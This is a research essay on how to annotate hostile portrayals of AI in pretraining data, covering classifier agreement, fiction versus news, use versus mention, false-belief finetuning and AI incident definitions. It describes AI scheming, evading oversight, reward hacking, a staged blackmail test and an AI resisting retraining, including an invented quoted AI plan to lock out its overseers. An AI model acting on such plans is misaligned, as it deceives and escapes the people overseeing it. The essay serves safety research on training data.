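Classifiers for register seem to have hit a limit. *Untangling the Unrestricted Web* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of language models on CORE and similar collections in 15 other languages, with 25 classes in all. Every model levelled off at about 80% on F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Neither more training examples nor more advanced models helped.

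Human annotators aren't obviously better. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) reports their agreement before they discussed their differences, also as an F1 score, at 78% for French pages and 84% for Swedish ones. Agreement was also 78% for the Finnish collection. Skantsi and Laippala, who built that collection, conclude in *Analyzing the unrestricted web* that well-trained annotators can label registers reliably. That conclusion is fair for linguistic research, but this level of agreement still leaves a lot of disputed labels for a developer who plans to delete documents.

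When Henriksson and colleagues removed documents with uncertain labels, scores rose above 90%. This supports their view that ambiguous pages, rather than weak models, limit the scores. But nobody cleaning a training corpus can count on scores that high, because the corpus includes the ambiguous pages.

WebOrganizer's scores are higher, partly because its test is different. Wettig and colleagues had a large language model label pages and trained a much smaller one to imitate it. They compared the two only on the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. On those pages, the small model gave the same format label 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time in the worst category. It therefore matched a confident label on about 73% of all pages. Reordering the categories and examples in the large model's instructions changed about 3% of even its confident labels.

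It is now practical to label an entire training corpus in this way. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 24-trillion-token dataset from the company Essential AI, has topic, format and quality labels on every document. A small classifier produced them, and its agreement with other annotators was within 3% of the agreement achieved by a model 64 times its size. As with WebOrganizer, this compares one model with another, so a developer who wanted to use such labels to find fiction should first have people check a few hundred pages labelled as creative writing and a few hundred labelled as news.

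The developer should also use the format label, not the topic label, to identify fiction. WebOrganizer's topic classifier ignores literary form, so it puts an excerpt from a book about a first date under social life rather than literature. It could put a novel about a murderous computer under software. Only the format label would mark the novel as creative writing, and even that label would miss a plot summary or a fan encyclopedia entry.

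### Mixed pages and missing context

Biber, Egbert and Davies report in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* that the four CORE raters split between two or three broad registers on 29.2% of web pages. They argue that many of these pages are hybrids that really do combine several purposes, such as a film review that also recounts much of the plot.

Their main evidence is that the even splits are concentrated in a few pairs of registers. Only seven of the 28 possible pairs appeared in more than 100 even splits each, and narrative with information and narrative with opinion made up 60% of all such splits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because narrative, information and opinion are also the three most common registers, so ordinary mistakes would be concentrated in the same pairs. The film review is more convincing, since two raters could reasonably call it narrative and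 two others could reasonably call it opinion.

Reader comments create another kind of mixture. Biber and colleagues found comments on 27% to 37% of pages in registers such as narrative and opinion. A sober news report about a chatbot could easily have a comment that retells the plot of *The Terminator*. WebOrganizer assigns each page only its most prominent format, so it would label the whole page news. For hostile portrayals, it would be better to allow several labels per document and attach each to the passage that supports it.

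Printed texts are seldom this hard to classify, because a news report comes in a newspaper and a recipe in a cookbook. Web pages have fewer such cues, and corpus builders remove some of them. The CORE raters could see the layout and site name on the live pages, but a classifier usually gets plain text. Wettig and colleagues measured part of this loss by training a version of their format classifier without the page's address, and agreement fell from 91.8% to 88.9%. The loss is probably greater for invented news, where the address of a site that publishes horror stories might be the only clue that the text is fiction.

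Cutting documents short removes still more. Wettig and colleagues' large model read at most the first 50,000 characters of a page, and their small one about 8,000 tokens. That is enough for a news report but covers only the opening chapters of a novel, though a title or byline normally appears there. Training excerpts can be even shorter. For most of their training, Tice and colleagues' models read no more than 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words. A passage from the middle of a novel can therefore reach a model with no title, no author and no sign that the killer computer is fictional, even if an annotator with the whole book would have no doubt.

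### Do models discount fiction?

One argument for labelling fiction separately is that readers discount it. People who watch *2001* don't conclude that their own computers are dangerous. If the same is true of language models, hostile AI in fiction should do less harm than hostile AI in the news, and developers could leave most novels alone.

The reply is that training does not require a model to judge whether a text is true, because a correct prediction of the next word counts the same in a thriller as in a newspaper. Hostile AI in a novel could therefore affect the model as much as hostile AI in the news.

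Both views are partly right. Tracking register helps a model predict text, because what comes next in a thriller differs from what comes next in a news report. The classifiers that Henriksson and colleagues tested were language models with some extra training, so a model can clearly learn the cues. A model might therefore learn that AIs *in thrillers* resist shutdown without learning that AIs in general do. This differs somewhat from how people discount a story, because such a model would still act like a thriller's AI whenever its situation read like a thriller. One such situation is a test in which an AI discovers an affair just before it is due to be replaced.

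The experiments so far bear on this only indirectly. The aligned documents that Tice and colleagues wrote greatly reduced misaligned choices, although every event in them was invented. So a model can learn from accounts of events that never happened. This doesn't show that a model learns from fiction, because the documents that looked like news or textbooks may have caused most of the reduction.

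OpenAI's results fit the idea that models learn what AIs do in a certain kind of story, since the effect of these documents faded as the tests became less like the stories. Two of the chat tests were exceptions. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents in a blackmail scenario, which is itself a story, but worse on a benchmark about human well-being, a result none of these ideas predicts. Later training in reasoning may also have erased effects unrelated to register.

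Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests assumes that science fiction influences models. Anthropic's stories about admirable AI systems can't confirm this, because the company used them together with documents about Claude's constitution. A related question is whether models learn less from text explicitly marked as false, but most novels carry no such mark on every page.

Tice and colleagues' documents could provide a much better test. They wrote about 2,800 misaligned documents for each scenario, spread across the six forms. Researchers could train one model on the science fiction versions and another on the news versions of the same scenarios, using equal amounts of text. They could then test both models with prompts that read like stories and prompts that read like ordinary work. If models discount fiction, the first model should change less than the second on both kinds of prompt.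 If models instead match the register of the prompt, the first should misbehave mainly when the prompt reads like a story.

In the meantime, annotators should mark invented events in a separate field and apply the hostility label to fiction as they would to any other text. A developer who later learns that fiction is harmless can filter on that field. If the guideline had exempted fiction from the start, someone would have to label all the novels again to find out whether they are harmless.

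## Depiction and endorsement

Annotators may agree that a text is reporting, or fiction, and still not know what its author thinks of the AI's behaviour. Safety researchers describe scheming machines because they want to prevent them, and a guideline that ignored the author's attitude would put their papers in the same class as a manifesto looking forward to the end of humanity. Asking annotators whether the author endorses the portrayal would be ambiguous, because "endorse" could mean approving of what the AI does, believing that AI will do it, or wanting readers to be warned.

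### One passage, three answers

Here is an invented passage of a kind common in essays on AI safety:

> A model in this position might reason, "If they find out what I want, they will retrain me. I will behave until they stop checking, and then I will lock them out." We have no reliable way to detect such reasoning, and companies should not deploy systems that may be capable of it.

Nearly every annotator would say that the author disapproves of the AI's plan and wants to warn readers about it. Whether the author expects AI to scheme is harder to judge. One annotator might say yes, because the argument depends on the danger being real, while another could cite the word "might" and say that the author claims only a possibility. If annotators are asked only whether the author endorses the portrayal, one who takes "endorse" to mean "approve of" will answer no, and one who takes it to mean "believe"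 may answer yes. They will count as disagreeing even if they understood the passage in the same way.

The AI's quoted reasoning could also appear word for word in very different texts.

| Text containing the quotation | Approves of the plan? | Expects AI to act this way? | Wants readers warned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety essay | No | At least as a possibility | Yes |
| Manifesto welcoming rule by machines | Yes | Yes | No |
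| Column ridiculing fears about AI | No | No | No |
| Textbook summary of the argument | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Real training documents can be as noncommittal as the textbook. OpenAI printed an invented news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a flaw, and its abstract neither praises nor condemns the monitor. According to the abstract, the feature explains why the AI made its choice and what the choice implies for future safety design. An annotator could reasonably label the abstract either a warning or just a summary.

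Belief, approval and the wish to warn matter to a developer for different reasons. If the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is right and models learn from text how AI systems tend to behave, belief matters most, and a sincere warning could do as much harm as a manifesto. Approval matters if models also pick up their values from the writers of their training text. The wish to warn has more to do with the downside of deletion, because many of the texts that a developer would most regret losing are warnings.

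### Use, mention and commitment

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A writer uses the word "bananas" to say that bananas have a peel, but mentions it to say that "bananas" has seven letters. By extension, a writer mentions someone's words when reporting that the person said them. Linguists call this attributed speech. The AI's reasoning in the safety essay is attributed speech with an imaginary speaker.

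Quotation marks don't reliably indicate mention, especially online, where writers often leave them out. In the sentence "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate", the writer mentions the claim without using them. Irony complicates this further, because one theory also treats it as a form of mention.

Commitment is how far an author vouches for the truth of a claim, which is separate from whether the author uses or mentions the words. Novelists use words without vouching for them. An essayist who quotes a prediction and adds "he was right" mentions the words and vouches for them completely. Identifying every quotation in a corpus would therefore not show which ones the authors agreed with. In the safety essay, the author vouches for the claim that an AI could reason this way, but not for any claim that one has.

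### How GPT-4 handled replies to hate speech

Counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech or misinformation, is a good test of whether a system can tell depiction from endorsement, because it repeats harmful words to reject them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, and social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its statement averaged 3.44 words, so a typical reply repeated a phrase rather than a whole sentence.

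The team first asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate, but it misclassified mention as use in 20.00% of replies to hate speech and 23.44% of replies to misinformation. It rarely misclassified use as mention (4.44% for hate speech and 3.89% for misinformation). GPT-3.5 Turbo made that second error more often. It labelled about half of the misinformation as mention, but only 8.05% of the replies to misinformation as use.

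The team then asked the models to identify hate speech and misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of the replies to hate speech and 10.21% of the replies to misinformation. Across both sets, its false positive rate was 15.78% on replies where it had missed the distinction between use and mention, and 4.54% where it had caught it. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that missing this distinction causes the wrong flags. The two rates don't prove this, because vague wording in a reply could cause both errors without one causing the other. GPT-4 also correctly classified most of the replies where it had missed the distinction.

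The team's prompting experiment is better evidence of a causal link. They either told GPT-4 that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, gave it worked examples of use and mention, or did both and asked it to reason step by step.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged as hate speech | Replies wrongly flagged as misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 8.89% | 10.21% |
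| Instruction only | 5.41% | 7.33% |
| Examples only | 5.02% | 5.28% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 4.18% |

With the full prompt, GPT-4 missed only slightly more real cases. The share of real hate speech it caught fell from 80.00% to 77.61%, and the share of real misinformation fell from 91.98% to 89.57%. Some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning, but the instruction reduced errors without it. An annotation guideline for hostile portrayals should therefore at least state the distinction and give examples.

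The remaining errors suggest which texts about AI a detector might mislabel. GPT-4 was more likely to clear a reply containing blunt words such as "fake", "lies" or "misleading", and more likely to flag one that calmly discussed vaccines, genes and mRNA. It also wrongly flagged 12.15% of replies to hatred of Jews but 0.76% of replies to hatred of migrants. A detector that made similar errors would be more likely to flag a measured paper on scheming than an angry column that calls the whole idea a lie, and might flag a text for mentioning "Skynet", whatever the author said about it.

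Verbatim quotation seems to make mistaken flags more likely. GPT-4 flagged 25.00% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.84% of those that didn't. The gap for replies to hate speech was similar (28.57% and 7.23%) but not statistically significant. The sample may have included only seven hate speech replies with quotation marks, since 28.57% is two in seven.

### Short tests and whole web pages

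*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an older set of tests, isolates the problem more clearly. The team wrote thousands of short test cases for hate speech detectors after interviewing staff at organisations that work on online hate, several of whom had complained that systems flag people for quoting abuse in order to call it out. In 173 cases, someone quotes a hateful statement to denounce it. In another 141, someone denounces a hateful statement by referring to it directly, for example by telling a person to stop calling a group disgusting. The team ran the cases on two versions of BERT, an early language model, and two commercial moderation systems.

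| System | Hateful cases caught | Quoting denouncements cleared | Referring denouncements cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 75.5% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| BERT, second training set | 65.5% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Perspective detected the most hate but was the least accurate on text objecting to it. SiftNinja did well on denouncements only because it labelled nearly everything as not hateful. Human annotators didn't have this difficulty. Five judged each case, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. Agreement on essays about AI would probably be lower, because these cases averaged fewer than nine words and the team avoided topics, such as humour, where the right label was disputed.

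Perspective's results also show how much an error rate depends on the test. Its score for attacks on identity wrongly flagged roughly 80% or more of the denouncements in *HateCheck*, but only 21.11% of the replies to hate speech in Gligorić and colleagues' later study. Google may have improved the system in between. The texts also differ, since the *HateCheck* cases include the whole insult in a very short sentence, while the later replies often repeat only a phrase and then argue against it.

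*Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) describes an early remedy for a model that misclassified every example of counterspeech that quoted or referred to hate. The program first finds the quotation, then decides whether the quoted words are hateful, and finally decides whether the surrounding text supports them. The same steps would suit the safety essay, where the rest of the passage opposes a hostile quotation. However, the method handles only explicit quotation marks, and its last step requires stance detection, which has its own error rates.

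Developers have since replaced all of these systems, and counterspeech is much shorter than most training documents. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to cleaning a corpus. They divided web pages into safe, "topical" (discussing a harm such as terrorism or self-harm) and "toxic" (promoting it). Two experts labelled 491 pages, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.77. GPT-4 Omni, with a prompt written for the task, identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. Gemini 2 Flash reached 76% and 55%, though the team had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni.

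On hate and violence, GPT-4 Omni's precision fell to 73% and its recall to 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent act without justifying it. They then used GPT-4 Omni's labels to train a small classifier, and most of its false positives were also pages of this kind. This is a serious weakness in a filter for web text, because the team estimates that toxic pages make up 2.1% to 4.1% of large web corpora and topical pages 3.4% to 10.6%.

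Designers of safety classifiers now plan for this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that screens prompts before they reach a language model, is designed not to treat sensitive vocabulary as sufficient evidence of harm, and lists journalistic, historical and educational requests as boundary cases. This is a design aim, not a measured result. The best current models would probably make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did on the counterspeech pairs, and the data is public, so this would be easy to test. But anyone labelling a whole corpus would usually use a small classifier, which may rely on vocabulary again.

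### Does a disclaimer stop a model from learning?

Distinguishing criticism from approval is useful only if a model learns something different from each. The most direct evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers teach a model something false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning to teach models false claims. They had one language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook extracts, all consistent with a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model already trained as an assistant, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained models generally applied such claims when writing code or planning a task, rather than only repeating them, and usually stuck to them when told that their training had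 included something false.

The team tested whether warnings would prevent this by putting a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that the document had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also identified which parts were false, and a third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as that a well-known golfer had turned down a move to a rival league. When asked directly whether the documents could be trusted, the models easily detected the disclaimers, but they didn't seem to use that information during training.

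If a model can come to believe a claim that a document explicitly disowns, critical framing may not make hostile portrayals harmless. A safety essay usually deplores the danger but presents it as real, which gives a model even less reason to reject the claim than if the document had labelled it false. The claim that an AI system might deceive its developers is also much more believable than the plot of *The Terminator*, so a disclaimer would probably do less to block it.

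There are three reasons to be cautious about generalizing from this result. The disclaimers appeared at the top of documents that otherwise asserted the claim sincerely, whereas a critic may argue against an idea in every paragraph. The training also concentrated tens of thousands of documents on a single claim. Finally, believing that AI systems scheme is different from scheming. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and note that values and larger systems of belief may behave differently.

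Framing did work when the team trained a model on synthetic conversations that each began with an instruction that the claim was false and the model must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary truthful character. A similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in the egregious claims but not in all the others. Since a pretraining corpus consists mostly of documents, an imaginary AI's speech in an essay may get only part of this protection.

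### Learning whom to trust

Models can learn to discount a source if other training data contradicts it. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on contradictory descriptions of chatbots from two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other training examples, not attributed to either outlet, agreed with one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers. The cake experiment provided no such evidence, because nothing in the added documents except the disclaimers contradicted the false claim. A real corpus falls between these two cases, since it contains many warnings about scheming AI and also many accounts of chatbots that simply answer questions.

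Models have also struggled to ignore a source in their prompt when told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a topic from a reliable source and an unreliable one, with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. When the unreliable source was fan fiction, it still influenced between 6.7% and 24.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, depending on the reliable source it was paired with, and about half of those by OpenAI's o3. Newer models may well do better, but pretraining is harder than this task because no one instructs the model to disregard fan fiction.

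### Approval and behaviour

There is less evidence on whether an author's approval or disapproval changes how a model behaves. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, sometimes go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether approval could prevent this. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and patch weaknesses. The training did not protect the model against the wider misalignment, so documents approving of reward hacking were evidently not enough to change what the model learned from reward hacking itself.

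In one comparison, Tice and colleagues found that general stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices less than their detailed documents about AI in high-stakes situations did. They suggest that models as small as theirs may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes test. The AI's actions and circumstances may therefore matter more than how warmly the author describes it.

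The OpenAI experiment partly supports the other side, since its misaligned documents did little harm on realistic tests. Those documents explained why the AI had avoided the alternative action, and at least some of them, like the news feature, presented the bad choice as something for safety researchers to study. The OpenAI team also mentions research suggesting that undesirable training data can even help when it is put in proper context. The team had no version of the same documents that celebrated the AI's choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether the analytical tone limited the harm.

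A cleaner test would use three versions of each scene: one that celebrates the AI's plan, one that condemns it, and one that says it is fictional. If a model trained on the condemning version behaved as badly as one trained on the celebrating version, disapproval would offer no protection. The third version would show whether calling the plan fictional reduces bad behaviour more than condemning it does.

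### What the answer would change

If models absorb hostile portrayals regardless of the author's attitude toward them, the label should ignore that attitude. This makes annotation easier, and flagging a critical essay along with the manifesto it criticizes is no longer an error. But deleting the flagged text would then do far more damage, because it would remove a large part of the research on how AI systems fail.

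If models do respond to framing, annotators have to record separately whether a text approves of an AI's behaviour and whether it claims AIs will behave that way, since a text that condemns scheming may still predict it. Treating a text that only quotes or describes a hostile portrayal as if it endorsed one would then be a serious error, and would mostly affect writing by researchers and reporters. Labels for whole documents might not be enough, because models often train on short excerpts. An excerpt could include a long passage of an AI's imagined reasoning but leave out the criticism that follows it ten pages later.

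The evidence favours the first possibility for claims about what AI systems do, but the question is still open for a model's own behaviour. The hostility label should therefore apply whether or not the text endorses the portrayal, as with fiction, and annotators should record approval and belief in separate fields.

Tagging would let a developer keep the critical texts, but it may do less than its advocates hope. Slocum and colleagues' standard method already put a short tag in front of every false document. The tag made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still treated it as true. Tags can influence style, though. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with web addresses attached. When the researchers started a model's output with Wikipedia's address, it produced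 less toxic text. This also worked on a model with ordinary training, so models seem to learn some of these associations without deliberate tagging.

A more precise option is to change only what the model learns from the quotation. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to produce the imaginary AI's "I will lock them out" just as it learns to produce the author's objection. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a method that lets a model read flagged words as context while training it not to produce them. The researchers tried it on a one-billion-parameter model, using about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents, sorted into "not toxic", "possibly toxic" and "definitely toxic". In one version they penalised the model for predicting flagged words, but only the definitely toxic ones, because extending the penalty to doubtful cases slightly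 degraded the model. For the safety essay, that would mean flagging only the two sentences of the AI's reasoning and training on the rest as usual.

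## Speculative risk and documented harm

An author who believes that AI systems act against people may be describing a remote possibility or last week's news. A yes-or-no field for belief can't separate the two, so annotators also need a scale of certainty. Four steps cover most texts:

| Step | Example | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An AI agent could delete a company's backups to prevent its own replacement. | could, might, if |
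| Predicted | By 2030, AI agents will delete backups to prevent their own replacement. | will, is likely to, a future date |
| Demonstrated in a test | In a simulated office, an agent deleted the backups to prevent its own replacement. | in a test, simulated |
| Happened in use | On Tuesday, an agent deleted a hospital's backups to prevent its own replacement. | past tense, a date, a victim |

All four examples meet the intent-based definition because the agent does the same thing for the same reason in every row. They differ only in how much of the story the author claims is real.

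The wording in the last column is only a guide. For example, "If the agent learns of the plan, it will delete the backups" contains "will" but makes only a conditional prediction. When a claim is attributed, the source and the reporter may vouch for different things. In "An engineer said that the agent deleted the backups", the engineer vouches for the deletion, while the reporter vouches only for the remark. Hedges such as "reportedly" weaken a claim but do not move it to another step, because "The agent reportedly deleted the backups" is still a claim about something that happened.

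To save space, headlines often drop the words that show a claim's source, uncertainty or setting. An article that begins "Researchers said an AI agent may have deleted files during an exercise" could run under the headline "AI agent deletes files", which presents a possible event in a test as a definite event in real use. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors of the database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, to check a headline independently before relying on it to decide what counts as an incident. They also tell editors to write "allegedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit but to state a court's formal finding directly.

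Software that rewrites text can cause the same loss. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is given the message "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores the promotion in its memory as a dated fact. When Kwon gave one memory program eight hedged rumours, an automatic checker flagged five of the resulting notes.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Organisations that track harm from AI have already had to draw a line somewhere on this scale. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

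- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is anything in the development, use or malfunction of an AI system that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It classifies each article about an event, then gives the event the most common label among its articles. If one article describes an injury and two discuss what might go wrong next, the event can be labelled a hazard even though someone was hurt.

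The AI Incident Database has a slightly wider definition. An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that no one has yet detected. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions for deciding whether a report describes an incident:

1. Is there a specific event?
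2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the event, so that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

An event is a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. It usually isn't a near miss if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. Forecasts, thought experiments and model errors that occur only in testing are normally excluded.

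Legal definitions also differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions and finds that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" mostly requires actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm. For example, SB 53 covers a frontier model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

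That exception makes sense for a regulator, who doesn't want developers to file an emergency report every time a safety test works, but it would be a bad rule for choosing training data. If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, detailed accounts of models deceiving their testers are among the texts most likely to matter, and both the database and the California law would exclude most of them.

### How consistently people apply the criteria

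The closest published agreement figures come from small studies of related tasks. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether incident records matched a precise question. They measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa averaged 0.56 for injuries and property damage involving driverless cars, and 0.68 for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.69 and 0.81). That difference may be due to chance, since one question had only three raters and the other had four.

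On the chatbot question, people agreed more on whether the harmful event had occurred (kappa 0.87) than on whether the conversation was of the right kind (0.51). Agreement may be higher still for physical harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes data on tangible harm as more consistent than data on intangible harm, because people can observe the damage.

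Annotators agree much less on how severe a harm was. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of the same ten incident reports. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.31. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five security incidents and disagreed most on the fields about harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, conclude that better definitions and examples reduce such variation but don't remove it. Annotators labelling hostile portrayals should therefore record whether harm occurred, but not how severe it was.

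Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot search also mixed up steps on the scale. The question was about users seeking support, and a language model found 12 matching records for 2025. Six described individual people. The other six weren't individual cases of harm to a user. Three described safety tests, and three were composite stories, one of them based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

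### Who or what is responsible

A text can document a terrible harm without presenting any AI as hostile. It is easy to confuse certainty that a harm happened with an AI's responsibility for it, because a real harm seems more damning than a possible one. Annotators should therefore record whether the harm happened separately from whether the text attributes it to a system acting on a goal, a malfunction, a person misusing the system, or a decision by a company or public body.

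| Text | Certainty | Responsibility | Hostile if intent-based? | Hostile if harm-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the wrong person after a face-recognition match | Happened in use | Malfunction and a police decision | No | Yes |
| A driverless car hits a cyclist it failed to detect | Happened in use | Malfunction | No | Yes |
| A fraudster uses a deepfake of an executive to steal money | Happened in use | Misuse | No | Yes |
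| A model lies to researchers in a laboratory to avoid retraining | Demonstrated in a test | System acting on a goal | Yes | No |
| An essay argues that future AI could kill everyone to secure resources | Possible | System acting on a goal | Yes | No |
| A regulator warns banks that lending software may discriminate | Possible | Company decision | No | No |

The harm-based definition used here counts a text only if it reports actual harm that an AI system helped to cause. The broad definition also includes danger, so it would count all six texts.

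The two definitions agree only on the regulator's warning, so two annotators who each used a different definition would agree on one text in six. Their Cohen's kappa would be −0.67, far worse than guessing. The six examples were picked for variety and exaggerate the disagreement, but they show how badly a guideline could fail if it said "harmful or hostile" and left annotators to choose.

In the face-recognition case, the software made a false match and the police relied on it, so responsibility has to be judged separately for each. The database's editors meet this problem often, and Atherton and McGregor warn them that "implicated" doesn't mean solely responsible. Sometimes no one can settle who or what was responsible, because causation depends on what would have happened without the system, as Paeth and colleagues point out.

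Much of the documented harm comes from people. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's records by cause, and one version classified 51% of them as intentional. The systems involved were most commonly used to generate deepfake videos. An annotator who took "intentional" to mean that the AI had intentions would mislabel cases of human misuse as stories about hostile AI. Documented harm can also be minor. Most of the 1,021 driverless-car incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in US records for 2025 involved property damage, not injury. A label based on harm would put a news item about a scraped bumper in the same class as one about a death.

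For these reasons, the intent-based definition still seems the better default. A harm-based label would suit research on the damage AI does, but it is of little use for studying what goals a model might learn.

### Detecting speculation

Linguists have been annotating uncertainty for nearly two decades. Speculation detection finds the words that signal doubt. The related task of event factuality detection classifies events by whether the text presents them as certain, possible, or not having happened.

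A word list seems suited to the first task. Kwon tested one on older collections of biomedical, encyclopedic and news text in which other researchers had marked the relevant words.

| Signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 89% | 94% |
| Hedges | 89% | 66% |
| Conditionals | 61% | 67% |
| Attribution | 91% | 49% |

English has few ways to say "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete, but the ways to express doubt or credit a source are open-ended. Kwon added forty phrases to catch a set of difficult examples, and recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%. On a second set of 14 examples written afterwards, recall was 14%. The problem with conditionals is ambiguity, since "if" can mean "whether" and "assuming" can refer to taking command.

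A language model found more hedges and attributions when Kwon asked it about one sentence at a time. On 200 test sentences for each task, recall rose from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attribution, with about the same precision. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that detection depends heavily on subject matter. Anyone using such a tool on essays about AI should therefore test it on that kind of essay first.

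FactBank (2009), the classic corpus for event factuality, covers 208 documents and records how certain the author and any quoted source are about each event. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 112,276 events. Two groups of annotators gave the same label to 96.1% of the events in a sample. But about 94% of all the events are plain facts, so annotators who used the labels in those proportions would agree 88% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.68.

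The same imbalance affected the models. The best system that Li and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 96.3% for events stated as plain fact, but averaged 47.6% across the five classes. It found 37.5% of the events that the text presented as possible. In a smaller test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning found 58.6% of them, but only 43.4% of the events it labelled as possible were correctly labelled. Writing about AI risk contains far more speculation than this collection does, so a tool could score well on general text and fail on writing about AI risk.

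*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested more capable models on FactBank, using a separate program to find the events. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.9% on identifying what the text's author presents as true, a record at the time. DeepSeek R1 was the best model at identifying what quoted sources present as true, but it scored only 25.3%.

The second score understates how well the models judged certainty. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the source, the event and the label exactly, and of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow sorted, 123 involved the wrong source and only 53 the wrong label. The label errors are still relevant, because they often labelled an uncertain future event as true or probable. Current models are far stronger than R1 and probably do better, but a sentence in which a researcher quotes a company's account of what its model might do combines every difficulty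 in the test.

### Labels that age

Suppose someone speculated in 2015 that "a future system might blackmail the people who plan to switch it off." In 2025 Anthropic's testers watched a model attempt blackmail in a staged scenario, so the idea has now been demonstrated in a test. Two annotators can therefore read the sentence correctly and still label it differently. One who goes by its wording will answer "possible", while one who goes by what has happened since will answer "demonstrated".

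Incident databases mostly classify reports by what has happened in the world. The AI Incident Database rejected an article about altered street signs that fool image-recognition software because no one had yet exploited the weakness. If someone used the trick on a real car, that reason would no longer apply, even though the article would be unchanged. *Not My Voice!* (2024) notes that CSET's scheme for labelling incidents lets a harm's designation change over time. Paeth and colleagues describe another scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and lets editors upgrade or downgrade it as evidence comes in.

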